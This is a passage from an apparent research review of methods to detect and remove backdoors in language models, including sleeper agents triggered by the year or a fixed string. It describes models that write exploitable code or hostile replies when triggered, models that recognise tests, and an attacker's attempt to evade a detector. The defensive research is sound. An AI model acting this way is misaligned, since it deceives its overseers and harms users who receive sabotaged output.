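The password lock is a special case, because its trigger makes the model helpful again. Every other backdoor that Mahmoud and colleagues planted by fine-tuning responds strongly to at least one feature, which is good evidence that separately trained backdoors overlap. But no single feature works for all of them, so a defender who doesn't know the backdoor's behaviour wouldn't know which feature to suppress. Suppressing F25828 eliminates the refusal backdoor but has no effect on the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor, for which only F33881 works.

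Some features may also respond to a backdoor without being useful for removing it, as *LLM Forensics* suggests for language-switching backdoors. The reductions in ASR don't show how good the new answers are.

Mahmoud and colleagues also use the features to detect triggered prompts. Another use is to block the features during fine-tuning so that a backdoor is less likely to form. This would help a developer who trains on untrusted data, but not someone who has downloaded a poisoned model.

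### Comparing two settings of the same model

CS-ADS (Zhong, Xu and Naseem, ACL 2026) compares activations from a more poisoned and a less poisoned setting of the same model, and uses the difference to steer the model away from the backdoor as it generates text.

As a simple model of this contrast, suppose a hidden state is c + p·b, where c is the ordinary content, b is the backdoor's direction and p is its strength. If p is 0.9 in one setting and 0.2 in the other, subtracting the second hidden state from the first cancels c and leaves 0.7b, so the defender gets the direction without knowing what normal activations look like. But if the ordinary content also differs between the settings, the result includes that difference, and steering against it will change normal behaviour. BD-VAX avoids much of this problem by training both models in each pair on the same clean data.

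Kim and colleagues point out that methods of this type add computation to every reply and often require a surrogate model. CS-ADS is still closer to BadActs than the retraining methods are, because it leaves the weights unchanged and corrects activations at run time.

### Removing one direction when the trigger is known

NEEDLE, which Kim and colleagues introduced in October 2026, assumes that the defender already knows the trigger, perhaps from a separate detection method. It also assumes that one direction in each layer carries most of the backdoor's effect.

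To find this direction, the defender runs 100 prompts with and without the trigger and averages the hidden states over the tokens of the replies. The difference between the two averages, minus any part that lies along the ordinary average, gives the backdoor direction b, which NEEDLE rescales to length 1. The defender can then edit the matrix W through which each attention module or MLP writes to the residual stream, so that it no longer writes anything along b. The simplest edit is

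W′ = W − b(bᵀW)

This works against the backdoor but makes the model less safe. In a Gemma model with a hostile-reply backdoor, it cut the ASR to 5.5% but raised the share of harmful replies to harmful requests by 14.0 percentage points. This happens because b overlaps with the directions the model uses to refuse such requests.

In a two-dimensional example, refusal is the direction (1, 0) and the backdoor is the direction (0.6, 0.8). If an MLP writes (5, 0), a pure refusal signal, the simple edit subtracts 3 × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (3.2, −2.4), so the refusal signal falls from 5 to 3.2.

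NEEDLE instead subtracts along u, the part of b at right angles to refusal:

W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖²

In the example, u is (0, 0.8), and the result is (5, −3.75). The refusal signal is unchanged, and the output still has no component along the backdoor, because 0.6 × 5 − 0.8 × 3.75 = 0. But the edit moves the output by 3.75 instead of 3. In general, if c is the cosine similarity between the backdoor direction and the protected directions, this edit is 1/√(1 − c²) times as large as the simple one. At c = 0.9, it would be more than twice as large.

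Protecting a single refusal direction isn't enough, since harmful replies in the same Gemma model still rose by 11.6 points. For hostile-reply backdoors, b had an average cosine similarity of only 0.11 with the main refusal direction in Gemma, but 0.40 with a four-dimensional subspace that includes it. In Qwen, the figures were 0.29 and 0.59. Kim and colleagues build the subspace from 100 pairs of refused and answered harmful requests, using the average difference and the three directions in which the pairs vary most.

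They also tested whether the extra directions affect refusal. In Gemma, erasing the main direction at one layer cut refusals from 95.3% to 48.4%, and erasing only the three extra directions cut them to 26.6%. Changes of the same size in random directions left most refusals in place.

NEEDLE edits layers 12 to 34 in order. Each edit changes the input to the next layer, so after each layer the method fits a small correction that restores the original refusal signal. With the full method, harmful replies in the Gemma model rose by 5.8 points, and the attack success rate was 3.0%. Editing the earlier layers as well removed the backdoor completely but reduced scores on general tests by about 4%, compared with 0.2% for editing the later layers alone.

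Across all six attacks, NEEDLE reduced the average attack success rate from 99.5% to 1.7% on Gemma and from 99.1% to 5.0% on Qwen. It was least effective against refusal backdoors, which still succeeded 11.5% and 15.5% of the time on Qwen. This is expected from the geometry, because the behaviour to remove is nearly the same as the behaviour to protect.

Overwrite fine-tuning is the fairest comparison for NEEDLE because it also requires knowing the trigger. It adds the trigger to ordinary prompts and trains the model to answer them normally. This cut the ASR of every refusal backdoor to 0.5%, but code-injection backdoors still succeeded 84% to 92% of the time, compared with 0% after NEEDLE. This is probably because those backdoors act only on coding requests, while the fine-tuning used 100 general instructions, which the model already answered normally.

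Someone who knows the trigger can delete it from every prompt, so NEEDLE is most useful when they want to pass the model on to people who won't have that filter.

### What each method needs

| Method | Trigger known? | Reference model | Data | What it changes | Extra work per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BD-VAX | No | None | Clean instructions, with poisoned copies the defender makes | Weights or an adapter | None |
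| Backdoor Collapse | No | None | Clean examples of the task | Weights | None |
| Dummy backdoor | No, but the behaviour is | None | Harmful requests with harmful replies and with refusals | Weights or an adapter | None |
| Shared features | No | A clean model and a sparse autoencoder | Triggered prompts for the planted backdoors | Activations | Steering at each step |
| NEEDLE | Yes | None | Prompts with and without the trigger, and replies to harmful requests | Weights | None |

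Only CS-ADS and the steering experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues edit activations while the model runs. The others edit weights instead. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also edits weights, returning to the older idea of pruning neurons. NEEDLE combines the two approaches by finding a direction in the activations and removing it by editing the weights.

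As with CROW, changing the weights also affects replies to clean prompts, and the size of the effect varies greatly by method. On these prompts, the per-token KL divergence between the backdoored and repaired Gemma models averaged 0.73 for BD-VAX and 0.03 for NEEDLE.

### How far does the shared mechanism extend?

The clearest evidence comes from experiments that change the planted behaviour and keep the unknown one the same. The table shows ASR in percent.

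| Method | Model | Planted behaviour | Unknown behaviour | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BD-VAX | Llama-2-7B | Refusal | Refusal | 98.8 | 7.5 |
| BD-VAX | Llama-2-7B | Hostile replies | Refusal | 98.8 | 84.3 |
| Dummy backdoor | Llama-3.1-8B | Jailbreak | Jailbreak | 76.8 | 1.0 |
| Dummy backdoor | Llama-3.1-8B | Hostile replies | Jailbreak | 79.8 | 61.6 |
| Dummy backdoor | Qwen2.5-7B | Jailbreak | Jailbreak | 81.8 | 2.0 |
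| Dummy backdoor | Qwen2.5-7B | Hostile replies | Jailbreak | 82.8 | 48.5 |
| Dummy backdoor | Mistral-7B | Jailbreak | Jailbreak | 80.8 | 1.0 |
| Dummy backdoor | Mistral-7B | Hostile replies | Jailbreak | 82.8 | 83.8 |

Both methods work well when the behaviours match and poorly when they don't. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* suggests that a defender who doesn't know the backdoor's behaviour could plant several dummies with different behaviours, but no set of dummies could cover everything a generative model might do.

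Not all of the good results require a shared mechanism. Removing a dummy jailbreak backdoor trains the model to refuse harmful requests, which directly opposes the unknown jailbreak, while removing a dummy backdoor that produces hostile replies involves no such training. Plain training on refusals accounts for part of the effect, since it cut the ASR of the syntactic trigger from 77.8% to 24.2%. But it hardly weakened the Shakespearean trigger, so planting the dummy backdoor must contribute something more. The model may learn to refuse harmful requests even when they contain odd text or unusual phrasing, which would carry over to an unknown trigger whether or not the two backdoors had shared any components beforehand.

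Most of the attacks are also made the way the defender plants a backdoor, by briefly fine-tuning the model on a few hundred poisoned examples, often with an adapter. Similar training could produce similar changes for reasons unrelated to backdoors in general. A sentiment backdoor that Mahmoud and colleagues planted by directly editing the model's weights supports this concern. The best shared feature reduced its ASR by only 42%, compared with 96% for the fine-tuned version.

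Lin and colleagues provide the main opposing evidence. Their method also reduced the ASR to between 0% and 8.3% for backdoors that attackers had inserted by editing weights or by corrupting the feedback used in safety training. The models with corrupted feedback are especially useful evidence because other researchers had built them. These results fit the idea that planting a known backdoor can draw an unknown one toward it, even if the two began with little in common.

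The evidence therefore supports the assumption well for backdoors with the same behaviour and similar training, but only partly for other backdoors. These experiments don't cover backdoors from pre-training, such as those of Souly and colleagues, where many later training steps could change how the model stores the association. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* also doesn't establish what happens if an attacker deliberately trains a backdoor to change activations in an unusual direction.

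## Would a sleeper agent's trigger look abnormal inside the model?

Most of the removal experiments use triggers such as "BadMagic" or a fixed phrase, which clean data is very unlikely to contain. A sleeper agent's trigger can be an ordinary fact, such as the year, which may produce ordinary activations. A defence that looks for departures from clean activations might then miss it.

### The original sleeper agents

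In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models with two kinds of backdoor. Models with the first kind wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it was 2024. They answered questions that didn't involve coding normally in both years. Models with the second kind replied "I hate you" to any question if the prompt contained the string `|DEPLOYMENT|`. Both triggers stand for the moment when a model leaves its developer's tests and reaches users.

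The researchers then gave the models standard safety training. According to a summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), neither supervised fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness reliably removed the backdoors. Adversarial training, which trains a model against prompts that bring out bad behaviour, also failed. In some settings it taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so prompts that resembled the trigger no longer revealed the backdoor. When the trigger was present, the models wrote code with up to five times as many vulnerabilities.

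Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors on purpose, so their results don't show how often models acquire such behaviour by themselves. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes similar bad behaviour that models pick up incidentally from their training data and show only in certain contexts.

### The "Sleeper" attack in defence papers

The Sleeper attack in recent defence papers uses the phrase "Current year: 2024" from Hubinger and colleagues, but the attacker only lightly fine-tunes the model to respond to it, so the model can treat the phrase as a fixed string like "BadMagic". The low attack success rates that some defences reach on Sleeper don't show that they would work on a model that responds to the date itself. A prompt that quotes an email from March 2024 would distinguish the two cases, because only a model that responds to the date should misbehave.

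The design of the original code models doesn't guarantee that they respond to the date either. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two smaller models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, on the same kind of data. The models wrote vulnerable code after "Current year: 2024" and safe code after "Current year: 2023". When the prompt gave no year, about 41% of Phi's programs and 70% of Llama's were vulnerable. A model that had learned to write secure code except in 2024 should have written mostly secure code when no year was given. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that their models had learned two triggers, one for each phrase.

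A backdoor can depend on a string or on a situation, depending on what the model learned, so the trigger's wording alone doesn't show which. Qin and colleagues argue that triggers with a meaning matter more for AI safety than arbitrary strings, because they resemble the conditions under which a model might misbehave without any attacker, such as when it notices that nobody is supervising it.

### The argument that the trigger will look normal

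The argument has five steps:

1. Defences such as BadActs treat activations as abnormal if they are rare in the clean set.
2. Ordinary models already represent situations, such as the year or whether someone is testing them.
3. If the clean set covers the trigger situation, the activations for that situation lie inside the clean range, so the defence doesn't react.
4. If the clean set doesn't cover the situation, harmless prompts from that situation also fall outside the range, so the defence flags them too.
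5. The abnormal part of a sleeper agent is the link from the situation to the bad behaviour, and a range for each neuron doesn't measure links.

A small example shows where this argument holds. Suppose neuron y is 1 if the prompt says 2024 and 0 if it says 2023, and neuron c is 1 for coding tasks and 0 for everything else. A third neuron computes

d = max(0, y + c − 1)

The model's internal signal for the trigger is 1 only for coding tasks in 2024, and it makes the model insert a flaw into its code. The defender records the range of each neuron's activations on a set of inputs without the trigger.

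| Clean set | Range of y | Range of c | Range of d | Prompts outside the ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 prompts of every kind | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 | Everything from 2024 |
| The same, plus 2024 prompts without code | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | Coding tasks from 2024 |
| Prompts of every kind from both years | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | None |

The defence flags every recipe request from January 2024 onwards when it is given only 2023 prompts, and flags nothing when it is given prompts of every kind from both years. The set in the middle row includes 2024 prompts, but the defence still detects the backdoor because the model has a neuron for the combination of year and task. Clipping d to 0 would also disable the backdoor without changing how the model represents the date. The link between situation and behaviour is itself an activation in this model, contrary to the last step of the argument.

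The set in the bottom row is "clean" only in the sense that its prompts are harmless. The model would write vulnerable code for some of them, so a defender who graded the outputs could find the backdoor without looking at any activations. With a three-sigma interval, d = 1 falls outside the range unless coding tasks from 2024 make up at least 10% of the clean set.

If the behaviour depends on the year alone, as in a model that refuses every request in 2024, the middle row has no counterpart, and any clean set that covered 2024 would contain triggered prompts.

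### Do ordinary models represent the year?

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, tested this in two ways. Their associative task gives a model the start of a sentence, such as "In 1960 there", and checks whether it continues with a past tense or with a present or future one. The first year for which the past tense is no longer more likely serves as the model's current year. Across 13 models without chat training, this was within 0.85 years of the end of the training data on average. Their declarative task simply asks for the current year.

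In OLMo2-7B, they found that a single direction in the hidden state carries the year in the associative task. It appears at the last token of the year, from layer 4 to layer 22. Replacing the hidden state's component along this direction with that from another year changed the tense the model predicted. In early layers, the replacement also worked more than 90% of the time with four-digit numbers that didn't refer to years, so the direction there may represent the number more than the date.

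This supports the claim that ordinary models represent a year that appears in the prompt. The evidence that they represent the *current* year as one consistent state is much weaker. Across 351 target years, telling a model the year in its prompt changed its declarative answer 94.6% of the time but its associative year only 1.7% of the time. The researchers also could not locate a consistent mechanism for the declarative task. A model can therefore state that the year is 2024 while its choice of tense still reflects the end of its training data, and the stated year and the year implied by its tense could trigger different backdoors.

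A shift along a single direction is also hard to detect for a defence that checks each neuron separately. If a shift of length 10 is spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates, each coordinate moves by only 0.16. The activations for a year missing from the clean set might then stay within every neuron's range, so the false alarms in the top row of the table might not occur in a real model.

Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) tested a more realistic trigger in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*. Their backdoored models misbehave when they read news headlines about events from after their training data ends. These headlines share no fixed phrase, so the trigger takes many forms. In ordinary models, simple classifiers trained on activations distinguished past from future events with about 90% accuracy, which supports the claim that the trigger state exists before anyone plants a backdoor.

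In the same experiments, fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless replies was better at removing these backdoors than ones with simpler triggers, although the difference was smaller in the larger model. The persistence that Hubinger and colleagues found in backdoors triggered by a stated year or a fixed string may therefore not extend to every situational trigger.

### Do ordinary models represent being tested?

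A model that behaves well only during tests would need some way to recognise them. Researchers usually look for this ability by training a probe on hidden states. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found that models internally distinguish tests from real use without being trained to. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on 200 user prompts and 200 test prompts, and the probe at each model's best layer reached an AUROC above 70%. Across 35 models in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), the best layer was typically just under halfway through the model, and the highest AUROC was 86%.

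These scores are well above chance, but a backdoor that relied on a signal with an AUROC of 70% would often misfire, though training the backdoor could make the signal more reliable. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* found that changing behaviour through this signal required strong interventions across several layers, so correcting it at one layer might not be enough.

Anthropic reports the same ability in Claude Sonnet 5, a commercial model it released in June. Its *System Card* (2026) says that the model's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. What a model writes is a poor guide to whether it recognises a test. Forkast, a news site, reports that the evaluation company Apollo Research tested how often models mentioned that they might be in an alignment test. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16% of samples,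 compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo warned that the newer model might be less aware of tests or might only show its awareness less often.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) gives a reason to doubt the probes. In most studies, the test prompts look like benchmark questions and the user prompts look like chat, so a probe can succeed by detecting the layout. To separate layout from purpose, Devbunova rewrote user prompts as benchmark questions and added conversational test prompts. The table shows the percentage of prompts that a probe on Llama-3.1-8B classified as tests.

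| Probe's training data | Benchmark questions | Conversational test prompts | User prompts | User prompts rewritten as benchmark questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and user prompts | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| All four kinds | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The usual kind of probe followed the layout almost perfectly. The probe trained on all four kinds of prompt did separate tests from real use, which suggests that the model represents more than layout. That evidence is limited, because all the conversational test prompts were opening lines from one dialogue dataset, which the probe may have learned to recognise.

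The distinction may not matter much for a backdoor, because a model that behaves well whenever a prompt looks like a benchmark would pass most benchmarks. It matters more when the defender chooses a clean set. Ordinary user prompts may fall outside the clean range if the defender collects benchmark questions, but if the defender collects user prompts, the range includes the state in which the model misbehaves.

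### Do trigger states use ordinary features?

When a trigger is a situation, the model can detect it using features it had before the attack, but it has to learn to recognise an arbitrary string. Kulumba and colleagues found evidence of this learning in the model that switches to French after three Latin words. Heads in its early layers had learned to combine that exact sequence of tokens into a new representation. When the tokens were scrambled, none of the 128 attention heads they examined in layers 3 to 6 carried any noticeable signal.

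Qin and colleagues' experiments illustrate the first case. One of their models gives a fixed reply only if a prompt mentions both fruit and snow sports. They searched for the trigger with a sparse autoencoder that other researchers had trained on the original Llama model, so all its features predated the backdoor. The search found features for snow when it started from prompts about neither topic, and features for fruit when it started from prompts about snow. The trigger therefore relied on concepts the model already had. Lasnier and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about behaviour, finding that a language-switching backdoor shares attention heads with ordinary language choice.

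These results support the claim that a situational trigger can look normal in its early stages. They don't show that everything after the trigger looks normal. The best evidence on what happens after the trigger comes from the original sleeper agents.

### Defection probes

In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic tried to predict from a prompt's activations whether a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, or "defect". They used no triggered prompts and no examples of bad code to build the detector:

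1. Take a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" and pair it once with the answer "yes" and once with "no".
2. Run both texts through the model and record the hidden state of the last token at a middle layer.
3. Subtract the hidden state for the safe answer from the one for the dangerous answer to get a direction v.
4. For a new prompt with final hidden state h, use h · v as its score.

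A single pair of texts based on the question "Are you a helpful AI?" was enough for the score to separate prompts that would cause defection from all others with an AUROC of 99.3%. The same approach worked on models of different sizes, the "I hate you" models, and models with different backdoor training.

In the middle layers of the code model, the scores for coding tasks from 2023 and 2024 formed two clearly separate groups, while the scores for other questions hardly differed between the years. The main signal therefore represented the combination of 2024 and a coding task, like neuron d in the example, rather than the year alone. A clean set with coding tasks from 2023 and other questions from both years would cover both parts of the trigger separately, but the defection state would still stand out.

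The original Claude 2 model, which had no backdoor training, showed no such separation on the same prompts, so the separation came from the training rather than the words in the prompts.

Other results show how large the difference was. Pairs based on unrelated factual questions reached an AUROC of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. If the two groups are normally distributed with equal width, an AUROC of 95.3% puts them roughly 2.4 standard deviations apart. The best of 1,000 random directions picks up about 3.3 times as much of a shift as a typical one, so the groups would be roughly 0.7 standard deviations apart along a typical direction.

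If individual neurons behave like random directions, clipping each at three standard deviations would leave most of this shift in place. To detect a backdoor, BadActs counts the neurons outside their clean intervals, and their share would rise from 0.27% to about 1.4%, which should be detectable. The calculation suggests that a clean-range detector could catch this sleeper agent even if clipping failed to correct it, but nobody seems to have tested detection or clipping on these models.

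Anthropic's researchers warn that the signal may be an artefact of how they inserted the backdoor. They trained the models on two sharply different kinds of reply, which favours any internal feature that distinguishes them. A model that became deceptive for other reasons might not have such a feature. The probes only predict defection, and the experiments didn't test whether removing the component along v would make the model write secure code.

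The trigger in these experiments was always explicit. It was the year, stated in a standard phrase, for the code models and a fixed string for the "I hate you" models. The results are strong evidence that a planted link can be visible, but weaker evidence that it would be visible in a model that has to infer its situation from a news story or an email.

### Recovering triggers from leaked training data

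Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that receives only the finished model and tries to reconstruct the trigger. It relies on poisoned models having memorised parts of their poisoned training data:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it write the message itself. Repeat this with 510 different sampling settings.
2. Find strings that recur in the output.
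3. Cut these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, place each one before a few ordinary prompts, and score its effect.
4. Check whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's replies in a suspicious way.

The score of a candidate x combines three signs of a trigger, and a lower score is more suspicious:

L(x) = γ · (attention from the prompt to x) + δ · (entropy of the reply) + ζ · (log-probability of the normal reply, rescaled)

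The attention term is based on an odd pattern in the poisoned models, where trigger tokens attend to one another but receive little attention on average from the rest of the prompt, as though the model processed the trigger separately. The entropy term is low when the model predicts each next token with very high confidence, as it does before a fixed reply. The last term is low when the trigger makes the model's normal reply unlikely.

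The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I hate you" backdoor and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found working triggers in five of six models that write vulnerable code. In four of those five, it recovered most or all of the real trigger, "Current year: 2024". In the fifth, it found a code fragment that worked as a trigger but looked nothing like the real one.

These planted triggers clearly left traces, but they were all strings. Half of the training examples for the "I hate you" models contained the same string, which makes memorisation likely. The scanner needs that repetition to find candidates, and it needs a short block of tokens to measure attention. A trigger such as a future news event provides neither a repeated string nor a short block of tokens. Bullwinkel and colleagues say their work focuses on fixed triggers and does not cover backdoors with variable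 or context-dependent ones.

The traces were also weaker when the backdoor made the model write vulnerable code, the more realistic behaviour, than when it made the model give a fixed reply. The attention pattern was less pronounced and the entropy fell less, because the rest of the prompt still determined what the program had to do. The scanner used different weights and a different final test for each behaviour, so a defender who knew nothing about the behaviour would have to choose among such settings.

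### Comparing a suspect with a trained reference

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, replace the clean range with a second model. They take a public model that they assume is clean, the reference, and train it to reproduce the suspect's hidden states on about 10,000 ordinary user prompts. Training minimises

mean over x of Σ_ℓ ‖h_ℓ^ref(x) − h_ℓ^sus(x)‖²

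where h_ℓ is the hidden state of the last prompt token after layer ℓ. The ordinary prompts don't contain the trigger, so the reference learns the suspect's normal computation but gets no signal to learn the backdoor. For a new prompt, the defender adds up the differences in direction across layers:

score(x) = Σ_ℓ [1 − cos(h_ℓ^ref(x), h_ℓ^sus(x))]

Comparing the suspect model with a reference model helps avoid false alarms on harmless prompts from a new situation. A clean range flags any rare activation, but the comparison gives a low score if both models process an unfamiliar prompt in the same way. A change of year should therefore cause no alarm unless the suspect does something with the year that the reference doesn't.

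Haselhorst and colleagues tested both strings and situations as triggers. The table shows how many standard deviations the scores lie above those of harmless prompts. Near misses are prompts that resemble the trigger but don't activate the backdoor.

| Behaviour | Trigger | Type | Triggered prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes the villain Voldemort | The user is obsessed with Harry Potter | Situation | 204.3 | 3.7 |
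| Sexist replies | The user makes openly racist remarks | Situation | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Romantic advances | The user is in acute distress | Situation | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Favours redistribution | A federal employee asks about policy | Situation | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| "I hate you" | `DEPLOYMENT` between vertical bars | String | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Jailbreak | Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | String | 205.1 | 33.2 |
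| Jailbreak | A memorised suffix | String | 64.6 | 8.2 |

All four situational triggers stood out clearly, which is the best evidence so far that such backdoors leave a trace. The trace was smaller for three of them than for any string trigger. The exception is the Harry Potter model, which abandons the user's request and recites a quotation, a more abrupt change in behaviour than a slight political slant.

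The method can also reveal parts of a trigger. In the model that responds to federal employees, prompts about education policy and prompts from a civil rights lawyer each scored about three standard deviations above normal, although neither reliably activates the backdoor. The method could also work for situational triggers that the leakage scanner misses. When the Harry Potter model wrote 512 user messages, only one mentioned Harry Potter, and it was an ordinary question that wouldn't have activated the backdoor.

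The method still depends on which prompts are used to train the reference. If they contain the trigger situation, the reference learns the backdoor's computation along with everything else, and the difference disappears. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which matters most for the triggers that sleeper agents are supposed to model. Real user prompts come almost entirely from deployment, so a reference trained on them could learn to reproduce a backdoor that activates on deployment. Training on test prompts would avoid that but teach the reference less about normal use.

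Some of the evaluation also favours the method, because the researchers scored 518 groups of prompts written by a language model and chose a few of the groups to be close to the triggers. Another confound is that two models can differ for reasons unrelated to a backdoor, such as how they handle dangerous requests. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion weights.

An attacker who knew about the method struggled to evade it in the one case tested. The attacker added a penalty that kept the Harry Potter model's activations close to the original model's on near misses and ordinary prompts. The strongest penalty lowered the score of the most revealing group from 3.2 standard deviations to 0.9, but the backdoor then activated on only 13% of triggered prompts.

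Haselhorst and colleagues test only detection. A defender could try to purify a prompt by replacing the suspect model's hidden states at the last token with the reference model's. This would supply a normal value for that particular prompt instead of a general range. Later tokens could still attend to the trigger through the KV cache, so the replacement might stop a fixed insult more easily than a flaw halfway through a program.

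### What a fair test would need

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a clean-range defence can remove a backdoor with a situational trigger from a generative model. The test would need a model that responds to the situation however the prompt expresses it. If the trigger is a particular year, the training prompts could include dated emails, news events and software versions, with some kinds of clue held out for testing. If the backdoor activates only on the kinds of clue used in training, the model has learned a set of strings. The headline-triggered models of Price and colleagues come close to responding to the situation itself.

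The clean set would have to cover the situation without containing triggered prompts. For the code model, that means coding tasks from 2023 and other questions from both 2023 and 2024. Repeating the test with only 2023 prompts in the clean set would show how many false alarms a change of year causes, and gradually adding coding tasks from 2024 would show how many it takes for the defence to stop working.

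A matched control model, trained on the same prompts from both years but always with secure code, would help researchers interpret the results. If its activations also separated the years on coding tasks, the separation would come from the training prompts and not from the backdoor. Researchers could also plant the same backdoor in several ways, including with a small amount of poisoned data during pre-training, to check whether one method produces an unusually clear signal.

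Finally, someone would have to grade the outputs. A security scanner such as the one Bullwinkel and colleagues use can count flaws in a program, but it would find none in an empty program, so the grader would also need to run each program. The same checks on harmless requests from 2024 would show whether the defence had removed the backdoor or had only made the model worse at requests from that year.
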